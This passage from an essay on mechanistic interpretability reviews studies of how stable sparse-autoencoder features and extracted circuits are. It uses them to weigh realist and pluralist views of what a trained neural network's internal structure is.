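For example, suppose a layer has two activations, 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The second has the smaller penalty, whether the penalty counts the directions used (1 instead of 2) or adds up their multipliers (5 instead of 7). The activations alone give no reason to choose one over the other.

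In work on autoencoders, a feature is usually one of these components, a direction together with its number in f. This definition does not specify what the feature represents. To find out what it might represent, researchers collect the passages of text for which the number is largest and describe what the passages have in common, or ask a language model to describe it.

### The same data, different features

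If a layer had one correct list of features, two autoencoders trained on it ought to find roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights.

The order of the features is arbitrary, so the two lists have to be matched before they can be compared. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder weights as when matched by decoder weights, and if both cosines were at least 0.7. This test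 is fairly generous, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42 per cent of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Even among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

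The unshared features were harder to describe on average, but many had clear content. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature would be active. The closest available match in the other autoencoder was active on short pieces of longer words, often in foreign languages, and the cosine similarity between the two features was only 0.10.

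Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in longer lists and more after longer training, and the overlap also depended on the type of autoencoder. Earlier researchers had found that runs on the language model GPT-2 shared more than 90 per cent of their features, but they had used shorter lists and ReLU autoencoders instead of TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose say runs differ because the loss function has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment can improve), and different seeds lead to different ones.

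These lists differ by more than a notational change of order or scale, because the matching removes differences in order and the usual training method fixes the length of each direction. But they need not be true rivals, since one list might have detailed features for law and a few broad ones for mathematics, and the other the reverse.

### Longer lists and finer features

Researchers already knew that a broad feature in a small autoencoder's list often splits into narrower ones in a larger autoencoder's list. For example, a feature for text in base64, which represents computer data with ordinary characters, split into three, including one for letters and one for digits. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) devised two tests showing that autoencoders of different sizes differ in more than their level of detail.

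In the first test, called stitching, the researchers added features from a long list to a shorter one. If a new feature made the rebuilt activations more accurate, it supplied something the short list lacked. If it made them less accurate, it duplicated something already in the short list. In that case, the researchers could exchange the overlapping features instead. They could not try every combination, so they used the cosine between directions to predict which features would overlap.

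Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder for GPT-2, 657 had no close counterpart in another with 768. One of the 657 was active on the phrase "make sure". In passages where it was active, the smaller autoencoder's average error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. The smaller autoencoder therefore left some things out altogether, rather than just representing the same things more coarsely.

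Other features in the long lists resembled several features in a short list at once. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary pictures that each show one of three shapes in one of three colours. An autoencoder could learn six features, such as "blue" and "square", and use two for each picture. A larger one could learn nine, such as "blue square", and use only one for each picture. The penalty favours the nine features, although they contain no extra information.

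In their second test, Leask and colleagues checked whether the features in an existing list of 49,152 were themselves combinations. They trained another autoencoder, with only 2,304 features of its own, on the directions of the features in that list. A feature for Albert Einstein combined components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. One for the Android operating system combined mobile phones, operating systems and cities in California. Given descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the feature's own description from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

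The components accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation among the original directions, so we can't conclude that the Einstein feature is just their sum. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a long enough list of features consists of indivisible units.

Some of this variety comes from differences in level of detail, as when a base64 feature splits into separate features for letters and digits. In the coloured-shapes example, though, the two lists carry the same information if every picture has exactly one colour and one shape. Anyone who knows which of the six colour and shape features are active can then work out which of the nine combined features is active, and vice versa. We can likewise describe the four-state system by naming its state or by giving two bits. The two lists of features conflict only if someone also claims that "blue" is a basic unit of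 the network and "blue square" is not, or the reverse.

### Unstable features in a stable region

Two autoencoders might also learn different directions within the same region of activation space. Similarly, any two directions that are not parallel are enough to reach every point on a tabletop, so two people could use completely different directions to describe it and still agree about which points are on it.

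Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of something like this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar one, again using a cosine threshold of 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

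These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues had shorter lists and compared only the decoder's directions. More training did not make their autoencoders converge on one list either. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent. Autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty had almost no unstable features, but they rebuilt the activations less accurately. Choosing between the lists therefore requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for stability.

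The unstable features contributed less to the model's predictions. They were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings. The researchers removed features from the activations rebuilt by the autoencoders and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next word. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they were active.

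To test whether the unstable features occupied a shared region, the group calculated the main directions along which the unstable features from one run varied. The same directions accounted for most of the variation among the unstable features of other runs. But the region was large. Its effective number of dimensions was around 60 per cent of the layer's total, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable features, so the agreement is much less specific than agreement on a two-dimensional plane would be.

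An artificial example shows how features could be unstable, changing from one training run to the next, while the region they occupy stays similar. Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of eight directions from a known list of 100. Eighty of the directions were spread throughout the space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80. The features for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although they occupied a similar region in each run. The group says the example shows one way instability can arise but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

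Whether two autoencoders' lists of features are rivals depends on what a feature is supposed to be. If a feature is only a coordinate, two lists for the same region of activation space may give the same information in different forms, as height and weight can be recovered from their sum and difference. If a feature is supposed to be something the model uses, the lists are conflicting accounts of what it uses. Overlap between the regions that two lists cover does not show that one list can be translated into the other. An autoencoder describes each activation with only a few features, and a combination that needs one feature in one list may need many in the other.

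### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a clear description of a feature shows that the feature is a real part of the model. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights, ranging in size from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In some versions they randomised everything, in others they kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words and pieces of words), and in others they used the model as it was before training.

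A language model described 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marks in a passage correctly showed where the feature was active. The scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. But when the researchers replaced each word's embedding in a trained model with fresh random numbers, the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

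A network with random weights can still preserve structure from its input text. If the same word always enters as the same list of numbers, the weights will transform it the same way each time, and an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word. "Active on the word *serendipitous*" may then correctly describe the feature without being evidence of anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look more like sums of a few components.

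In Heap and colleagues' study, the trained and random networks did differ on one measure, which was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random ones most features remained tied to one word or a few. Gerasimov and colleagues found a second difference, in stability. When they repeated their study on a random version of GPT-2, hardly any features were stable across seeds, although many still had descriptions that scored well.

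The control shows that a good description is too weak a standard for deciding between two lists of features, because features of a network with nothing to explain can meet it. As Heap and colleagues say, the control does not show that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. Stability is a stricter standard, but a feature could be stable because every run uses the same type of autoencoder and the same penalty.

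### One mechanism or many

Different methods of circuit discovery find different connections, just as different autoencoders find different directions. In a language model, the components of a circuit are usually attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, and blocks of ordinary units. A connection is one component's contribution to another's input. Pythia 1.4B has about 80,000 such connections, so nobody can test every possible circuit as the researchers did with XOR.

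Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", the right answer was "D". Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, from rare to common, and a control condition mixed all four bands. The researchers extracted a circuit three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

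To extract the circuit, a program runs the model on a normal sequence and on a corrupted one in which random words replace the second "A B C". It then replaces each connection's normal value in turn with the corrupted one. If the model's output hardly changes, the program leaves that connection out of the circuit.

The circuits for different word-frequency bands contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger, but these differences do not show that a model copies rare and common words in different ways. Connections found with only one band also helped with the others, and internal activity from one band could replace activity from another. In the four larger models, a core of connections that appeared for most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions with the same band gave different circuits.

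Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method picks one of many circuits that do the same job. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two different rules, depending on a cue. Their tests detected the difference in all six models where other tests had confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The tests could have missed small effects, and they did not cover differences within a single component.

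Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each chosen component, even those that the extraction left out. This raised the measured accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits that look equally adequate under the looser test may therefore differ widely under the stricter one.

If this account is right, the circuits are compatible, partial descriptions of one mechanism. Each includes the main components and a different selection of minor ones. But Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports circuits that are much harder to combine. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would explain a system the same way in the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

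The study used GPT-2 and the task of continuing sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- the objective for scoring connections
- the way of disabling a connection
- the type of corrupted sentence
- the measure of a circuit's success
- the threshold for including connections
- the wording of the sentences
- the random seed, which selected the sample of sentences

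Every option came from published software. One of the seven scoring objectives did not run, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the threshold.

The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most to the behaviour and how widely the contributions were spread across components. Two combinations of choices led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent of the total) attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next (28.5 per cent) attributed it to a few components in late layers. Fixing the measure of success, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the rate of disagreement only to 59.4 per cent.

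Much of this disagreement comes from differences in level of detail, because the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers named in the statements, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagreed, which a difference in size cannot explain. Random circuits disagreed 38.2 per cent of the time in the same comparison, so the method's results were not just chance.

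Mahale also checked whether the circuits were interchangeable in function, as Bayat Makou and colleagues would predict. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 per cent of the sentences. Two circuits that are each right 70 per cent of the time would agree on 58 per cent of sentences by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if their successes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that these circuits are not versions of one mechanism.

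The low kappa shows that the circuits succeed and fail on different sentences, but not that they are equally adequate rivals. Their accuracy rose with size from 0.51, about chance for a choice between two names, to 0.95, and a third of the circuits had only ten connections. Circuits that barely do the task can disagree without being rival accounts of how the model does it well. By contrast, two circuits that are each right on 95 per cent of the sentences must agree on at least 90 per cent of them, even if they share no errors and kappa is therefore close to 0.

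The two studies also extracted their circuits differently. Mahale used methods that estimate the importance of all connections at once. Bayat Makou and colleagues had rejected one such method because it can select connections that don't join up into a working circuit. On their copying task, the circuits it found recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the larger models' accuracy, while circuits of the same size found by elimination recovered 79 to 99 per cent. The method may do better on Mahale's task, but some of the variety in that study could come from poor circuits.

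Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the analyst's choices fixed, apart from a check on the threshold. Their circuits could be interchangeable even if disabling connections in a different way would have led to a circuit that works differently. Mahale has published a plan to repeat the study on Pythia 160M, one of the models they used, but had not run it as of August 2026.

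## What the positions say about a trained network

Mahale found that analysts can reach conflicting accounts of the same language model by making different but defensible choices. Researchers often present such an account as a diagram, in which labelled boxes stand for components and arrows show how the components affect one another.

### A diagram of a car detector

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reproduces a diagram that Chris Olah and other researchers published in 2020. The diagram shows part of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. One component responds to car windows, another to car bodies and a third to wheels, and all three affect a component that responds to whole cars.

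In Frigg and Nguyen's terms, the diagram denotes part of InceptionV1 and represents it as a device that recognises a car by its parts. Users need a key to read the arrows. An arrow might mean, for example, that the more active one component is, the more active it makes the next. Users then impute this arrangement to the network.

People can use the same diagram for different purposes. An engineer might use it to find out why the network mistakes a bus for a car. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it to illustrate the claim that the network learned concepts of windows and wheels on its own, although its designers trained it only to name the right category.

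The labels in such a diagram can be wrong. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention image classifiers that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. If the photographs that most strongly activate a component all show fish, someone might label the component "fish" even though it responds to fingers. Sharkey and colleagues also describe a subtler error in sparse autoencoders. A feature labelled "begins with e" may respond to most such words but stay inactive on "elephant", because the autoencoder has a separate feature for that word and its penalty is lower when it uses one feature instead of two.

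An arrow can be wrong too, because a component can carry information about wheels that the rest of the network does not use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the input. For example, if researchers copy the "wheel" activations into a run on a photograph of a dog, the network should become more likely to treat the photograph as containing a wheel.

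Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a component, such as a neuron or a direction, and for what it represents, such as a wheel. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Analysts can agree about one and disagree about the other. In the small XOR network, two explanations differed on the vehicle because they assigned the step "at least one" to different units. If one analyst labels a component "fish" and another labels the same component "fingers", they disagree about its content.

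The diagram represents the network, but it is less clear whether the wheel component represents wheels. Van Fraassen holds that a thing represents only because people use, make or take it to represent something, and nobody uses this component to stand for a wheel. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, suggests that the network itself is the user. Harding's conditions make this suggestion more specific, since they require later parts of the network to depend on the component. If a round clock activates the component and the network then outputs "car", the component has misrepresented the clock, even if nobody notices.

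Kieval also warns that methods for finding such components explain the network rather than the things in the photographs. Someone could learn from the diagram that InceptionV1 relies on wheels without learning anything about cars.

### Whether van Fraassen's argument carries over

Van Fraassen argues that a model can share a storm's structure only after somebody has represented the storm as made of certain parts, because a storm is not a set. A trained network seems different because its designers specify it as a graph of mathematical operations and training supplies the weights. We therefore have a set of elements and relations from the start, which Reichenbach could not find for physical things.

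The computer that runs a network needs describing as much as a storm does. Its chips have temperatures as well as voltages, and engineers decided which voltages count as which numbers. But interpretability researchers study the network, which could run on many computers, so they can take the engineers' description for granted, just as van Fraassen thinks every scientist has to start from some description.

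Even if van Fraassen's argument doesn't apply to a network's original specification, it does apply to simpler descriptions of the network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that we can write any network as a graph with a single inner variable that computes the whole output, or with one variable for every neuron. Other graphs have layers or attention heads as their variables. All of these can be correct descriptions of the same calculation. To ask whether an algorithm shares the network's structure, we have to choose one graph and say which of its states correspond to which states of the algorithm.

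### The weights as the real structure

A realist could say that the network's real structure is its original specification, the graph and the weights. This specification is enough to predict every output and the effect of every intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare someone who has it to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move any atom at will. The specification also determines every other fact about how the network responds, because two networks with the same graph and weights cannot respond differently to the same photograph. Quine defended the special position of physics in a similar way.

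A critic can point out that the weight file includes details that don't affect the network's output, such as the order of the hidden units. The realist can answer that the real structure is whatever all the equivalent files have in common.

The complaint that the specification explains very little is harder to answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that, for any input, we can write out every calculation that leads to the output. This list formally proves that the network gives that output, but it is long and unilluminating. The realist may reply that a true description need not be illuminating, which seems right. But someone who asks how the network recognises cars will still want another description. Single units are an unpromising basis for one. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads also respond to several unrelated things and that whole layers seem too coarse.

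Everyone accepts the weights, just as both engineers accept the table of transitions, so the dispute is about coarser descriptions, such as whether the network recognises cars by their parts, or where a language model compares two names. Unlike the sealed box with four lamps, a network has no hidden contents that could settle these questions. If two coarser descriptions fitted every activation and every possible intervention equally well, a follower of Quine would call the choice between them indeterminate. But researchers test only some inputs and interventions, so two descriptions may fit equally well only because nobody has run the test that would distinguish them.

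### One structure to discover

Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints". Their review combines the views of 29 researchers, who do not all agree with everything in it. They hope that the right decomposition would explain how networks generalise to inputs that were not in their training data.

They also judge existing methods against this hope. Sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on conversations had one. Sharkey and colleagues consider this a defect in a method meant to find the basic units of a network's computation. If those units belong to the network, they should not depend on which texts an analyst chose. The method also loses much of the information in the activations. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder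 with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

These failures show that a decomposition can be poor, but not that a perfect one exists. Sharkey and colleagues admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, which makes it hard to say what finding a network's real divisions would involve. Williams and colleagues add that some of the failures count as failures only if a correct decomposition exists. For example, one autoencoder has a single feature for base64 text and a larger one has three, which is a problem only if there is a correct number of features to find.

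The realist can reply that scientists often investigate things before they can define them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists posited to explain what they could see. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that a theory of generalisation might provide a reason to prefer one decomposition. If the theory identified the structure that lets a network succeed on new inputs, researchers could look for that structure instead of choosing whichever decomposition they found easiest to read. Several theories of generalisation exist, but nobody has yet turned one into a successful method for dividing a network into parts.

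Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more directly for a single structure. They define a network's ur-explanation as the ideal account of how its learned internal structures produce its outputs. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly predicts the activations at every layer as well as the outputs. So an explanation that predicts only the outputs can be useful without being faithful.

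Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view by adapting the argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were badly wrong. They argue that a network's accurate predictions about new photographs or sentences would be a miracle if nothing inside the network corresponded to the structure of the world. They then apply the argument to explanations of networks. Suppose a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations meet Harding's conditions when researchers intervene. It would then be a miracle, they argue, if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation. They conclude that we should be realists about features and that each network's ur-explanation is unique.

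But we can't tell from a network's success which structure it has found. It is no miracle if a classifier that looks for fingers does well on new photographs of fish, as long as people are holding the fish in those photographs too. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the kind we do on a clock face, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers understood only afterwards that it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves. Its correct answers were a reason to think that it had some method, but not that it had this one.

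An explanation's success doesn't show that it is the only correct one either, because incompatible explanations can succeed equally well, as they did for the XOR network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be accurate at every layer, so they could say that the XOR tests were too easy. But no explanation meets that standard better than the complete list of calculations, which they find unilluminating. They need a further requirement, such as brevity or intelligibility, and they accept that which explanation is best depends on what people already understand and what they want to do.

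Perhaps the ur-explanation is unique but people can describe it in many ways. This view is consistent, and it would explain why Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow purposes to matter. But it needs another argument that there is only one ur-explanation, because the success of several rival explanations doesn't show that they all describe the same thing.

It is unclear how many researchers are realists. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) reviewed five papers from 2016 to 2020 on what neural networks represent and found structural realism "notably absent". Three papers treated structure as something people impose to organise and predict their experience, and the other two fell under other kinds of structuralism. But the sample is small and predates most of the work on circuits and sparse autoencoders in language models. One person chose and classified all the papers, and chose them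 partly because they did not require specialist knowledge.

Culcu counts one paper as treating structure as imposed, partly because the paper describes interpretations as serving human goals. But an interpretation can serve human goals and still be right about the network. By contrast, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe mechanistic interpretability as a type of scientific realism that aims to find the one true algorithm, and they reject that aim.

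### Answers that depend on the question

Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models that divide a system in different ways. They think researchers who want to control a network's outputs may need to divide it differently from those who want to understand how it generalises or to detect deception.

A critic may worry that pluralism means no decomposition can fail, because its defenders can always say it suits some other purpose. Pluralists can reply that each decomposition still has to support correct predictions and successful interventions. Williams and colleagues also recommend studying a model's behaviour in unusual cases, since different algorithms may fail in different ways. For example, a model that has memorised sums of two-digit numbers should fail on longer numbers, while one that carries digits correctly might not.

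Some claims about networks still exclude each other. If one researcher says that a model compares two names only in its fifth layer and another says it does so only in its ninth, a pluralist cannot accept both. But the disagreement may come entirely from the word "only". Méloux and colleagues emphasise overdetermination, in which each of several mechanisms is enough to produce the same behaviour. They cite a study in which removing components that had seemed important did not change a model's behaviour, because other pathways could perform the same function. In such a case, both mechanisms are real, and both researchers are wrong to say that theirs is the only one.

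Méloux and colleagues distinguish this from underspecification, in which several explanations fit the data but may disagree about new cases. They think that in both cases the tests researchers use often do not single out one explanation. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed related to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the large number of tests. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with the language model BERT, whose weights they had set at random. A simple classifier trained on its activations could predict better than chance whether text from a film review was positive or negative.

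Comparing a trained network with a random one would eliminate some of these false discoveries, but Méloux and colleagues call this a very low bar. They propose that researchers first specify three things: the questions that an explanation has to answer and how much each matters (μ), the kinds of explanation they will consider (E), and a way of measuring errors (D). They can then calculate the average error of an explanation e:

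L<sub>μ</sub>(e) = average over the questions q of D(q(C), S<sub>e</sub>(q))

Here q(C) is the true answer to q for the network C, and S<sub>e</sub>(q) is the answer that explanation e implies. The best explanation has the smallest average error. It is identifiable if every other explanation with the same average error differs from it only in ways that the researchers have agreed to ignore.

Suppose a network contains two pathways, A and B, and either alone is enough to produce the right output. The table shows what happens when researchers remove pathways and what three explanations predict.

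| Intervention | Actual output | Prediction if only A matters | Prediction if only B matters | Prediction if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Remove A | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Remove B | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Remove both | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

If all four questions matter equally and each wrong prediction counts as one error, the three explanations have average errors of 1/4, 1/4 and 0. The first two tie if researchers consider only explanations with a single pathway, but the third has the lowest error if they also consider explanations with alternative pathways. The network is the same in both cases, so the results differ only because the researchers considered different kinds of explanation.

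Méloux and colleagues therefore hold that a network has no single correct explanation, but that there is an objective answer once researchers have fixed these three things. This partly answers the complaint that pluralists can excuse any result, because researchers cannot declare a favourite explanation the winner after the test. They could still choose questions that favour it.

A realist will object that we often want to know what a network will do in situations nobody has thought of. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model for medical advice cannot list every case in advance. An explanation that works for every listed case may fail on the next one, and the realist thinks we can trust it there only if it correctly describes the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues could reply that realists also have to judge an explanation by a limited number of tests, and that calling it true adds no evidence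 about the next case. They also want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is, and the uncertainty should be large when many explanations fit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that we also need a way to measure precision. Méloux and colleagues could agree with both points, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. The remaining disagreement is over whether explanations at different levels of precision all approximate one ideal explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think they do, while Méloux and colleagues' method works either way.

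### When two interpretations count as the same

People who look for real structure in what adequate descriptions share need to know when two descriptions amount to the same thing. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. In practice they allow approximate equivalence, and measure the distance between interpretations A₁ and A₂ as

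d<sub>interp</sub>(A₁, A₂) = d<sub>H</sub>(I₁, I₂)

where I₁ and I₂ are the sets of their implementations and d<sub>H</sub> is the Hausdorff distance. To find it, we go through the members of both sets, measure how far each is from the nearest member of the other set, and take the largest result. For the sets of numbers {0, 1} and {0, 4}, the largest result is 3, because the nearest number to 4 in the other set is 1.

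Whether two interpretations are equivalent depends on how we allow an interpretation to match a model. Under rule 1, one interpretation of the four-state system has a fixed bit, a, and a second bit, b, that flips when a is 1, while another has two bits that exchange values. If we may code the states however we like, every system that implements one also implements the other, so the two are equivalent. But they are not equivalent if each bit must have its own switch, because a box with switches for a and b implements only the first.

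Sun and Toneva also give two extreme cases for networks. If the interpretation is the circuit itself and only one way of matching is allowed, it has a single implementation. If the interpretation describes only the final output and any way of matching is allowed, every circuit that produces that output implements it. The triviality theorem implies something similar for more detailed algorithms, since under it networks that perform a task implement every algorithm for that task. The interpretations would then share little more than the task.

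This is a serious objection to using equivalence to find the real structure, because we have to choose the permitted matches before we can say what is shared. Defenders can answer that we can test the choice on models whose algorithms we already know, as Sun and Toneva did. They wrote six algorithms by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates, since a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no duplicates must contain them all. They built a transformer for each algorithm and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

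Their method compares models without describing the algorithms. It takes a model, a variant of that model and a second model, and checks whether the first model's activations are at least as similar to the variant's as to the second model's. Activations count as similar if a linear function can convert one set into the other with little error. The method then repeats the comparison starting from the second model. If the models use the same algorithm, the variant should be the closer one only about half the time. With s such results in n rounds of two comparisons, the score, called congruity, is

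1 − |s/n − 1|

In 100 rounds, 100 such results give a score of 1, 150 give 0.5 and 200 give 0. Variants of the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among sorting algorithms, but 0.01 between sorting algorithms and those that look for duplicates. The method therefore detected both the exact algorithm and the broader type.

Sun and Toneva also prove that activations and interpretations constrain each other, under assumptions that include a limit on how much a small change to a circuit can change the activations. A large difference in activations implies a difference in interpretation, unless differences in output or other approximations account for it. The implication in the other direction is weaker, because similar activations guarantee similar interpretations only if the implementations of each interpretation do not vary much.

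Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech, and found a score of 0.48. This was their baseline for loosely related tasks, yet it is higher than the average among the sorting algorithms. The scores were higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which Sun and Toneva expected to depend more on grammar.

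### Whether separately trained networks converge

If independently trained networks turned out to have the same internal structure, realists would have an argument that doesn't depend on any one analyst's choices. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks represent things more similarly as they become larger and better at prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that their argument from success could explain such a trend, because better networks would be getting closer to the real structure of whatever produced their data.

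Sun and Toneva's results on language models are mixed. They compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, ranging from 85 million to 2.9 billion weights, on sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for such sentences, and that Pythia models of many sizes use a different one. Sun and Toneva's similarity scores largely agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were more similar to some of the GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

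A realist can take encouragement from the agreement within each family, because the larger models did not simply develop new methods. But models in a family have similar designs and training data, so the agreement may come from those rather than from the task. The low scores between families suggest that the task can be solved in more than one way. To make variants of each model, Sun and Toneva changed only components that earlier researchers had left out of its circuit. Analysts who made different choices might have found a different circuit, which could have changed the variants and the scores.

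The comparison also covers only one task, in models that are small by current standards. A defender of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis could say that the hypothesis is about larger, more capable networks, so small ones can be expected to disagree. That may be right, but agreement among larger networks would not be enough to support realism, because companies train many of them on similar text, and Heap and colleagues found that even random networks preserve some of the structure of their inputs. The similarity would also have to persist across different data and designs, and exceed what random networks show.

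Convergence between networks would support the claim that they discover structure in the world. A separate claim is that a particular network has one real structure of its own. Differences between networks do not count against this claim, since two clocks can each have a definite mechanism even if the mechanisms differ.

Convergence would not prove the second claim either. By Sun and Toneva's measure, two sets of activations are the same if a linear function converts one into the other. If one network recorded people's height and weight and another recorded the sum and difference of the two, the networks would be perfectly similar by this measure. This result would help someone who looks for structure in what adequate descriptions share, because both networks contain the same information about people. But it gives no reason to prefer height and weight to their sum and difference, or b to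 c.
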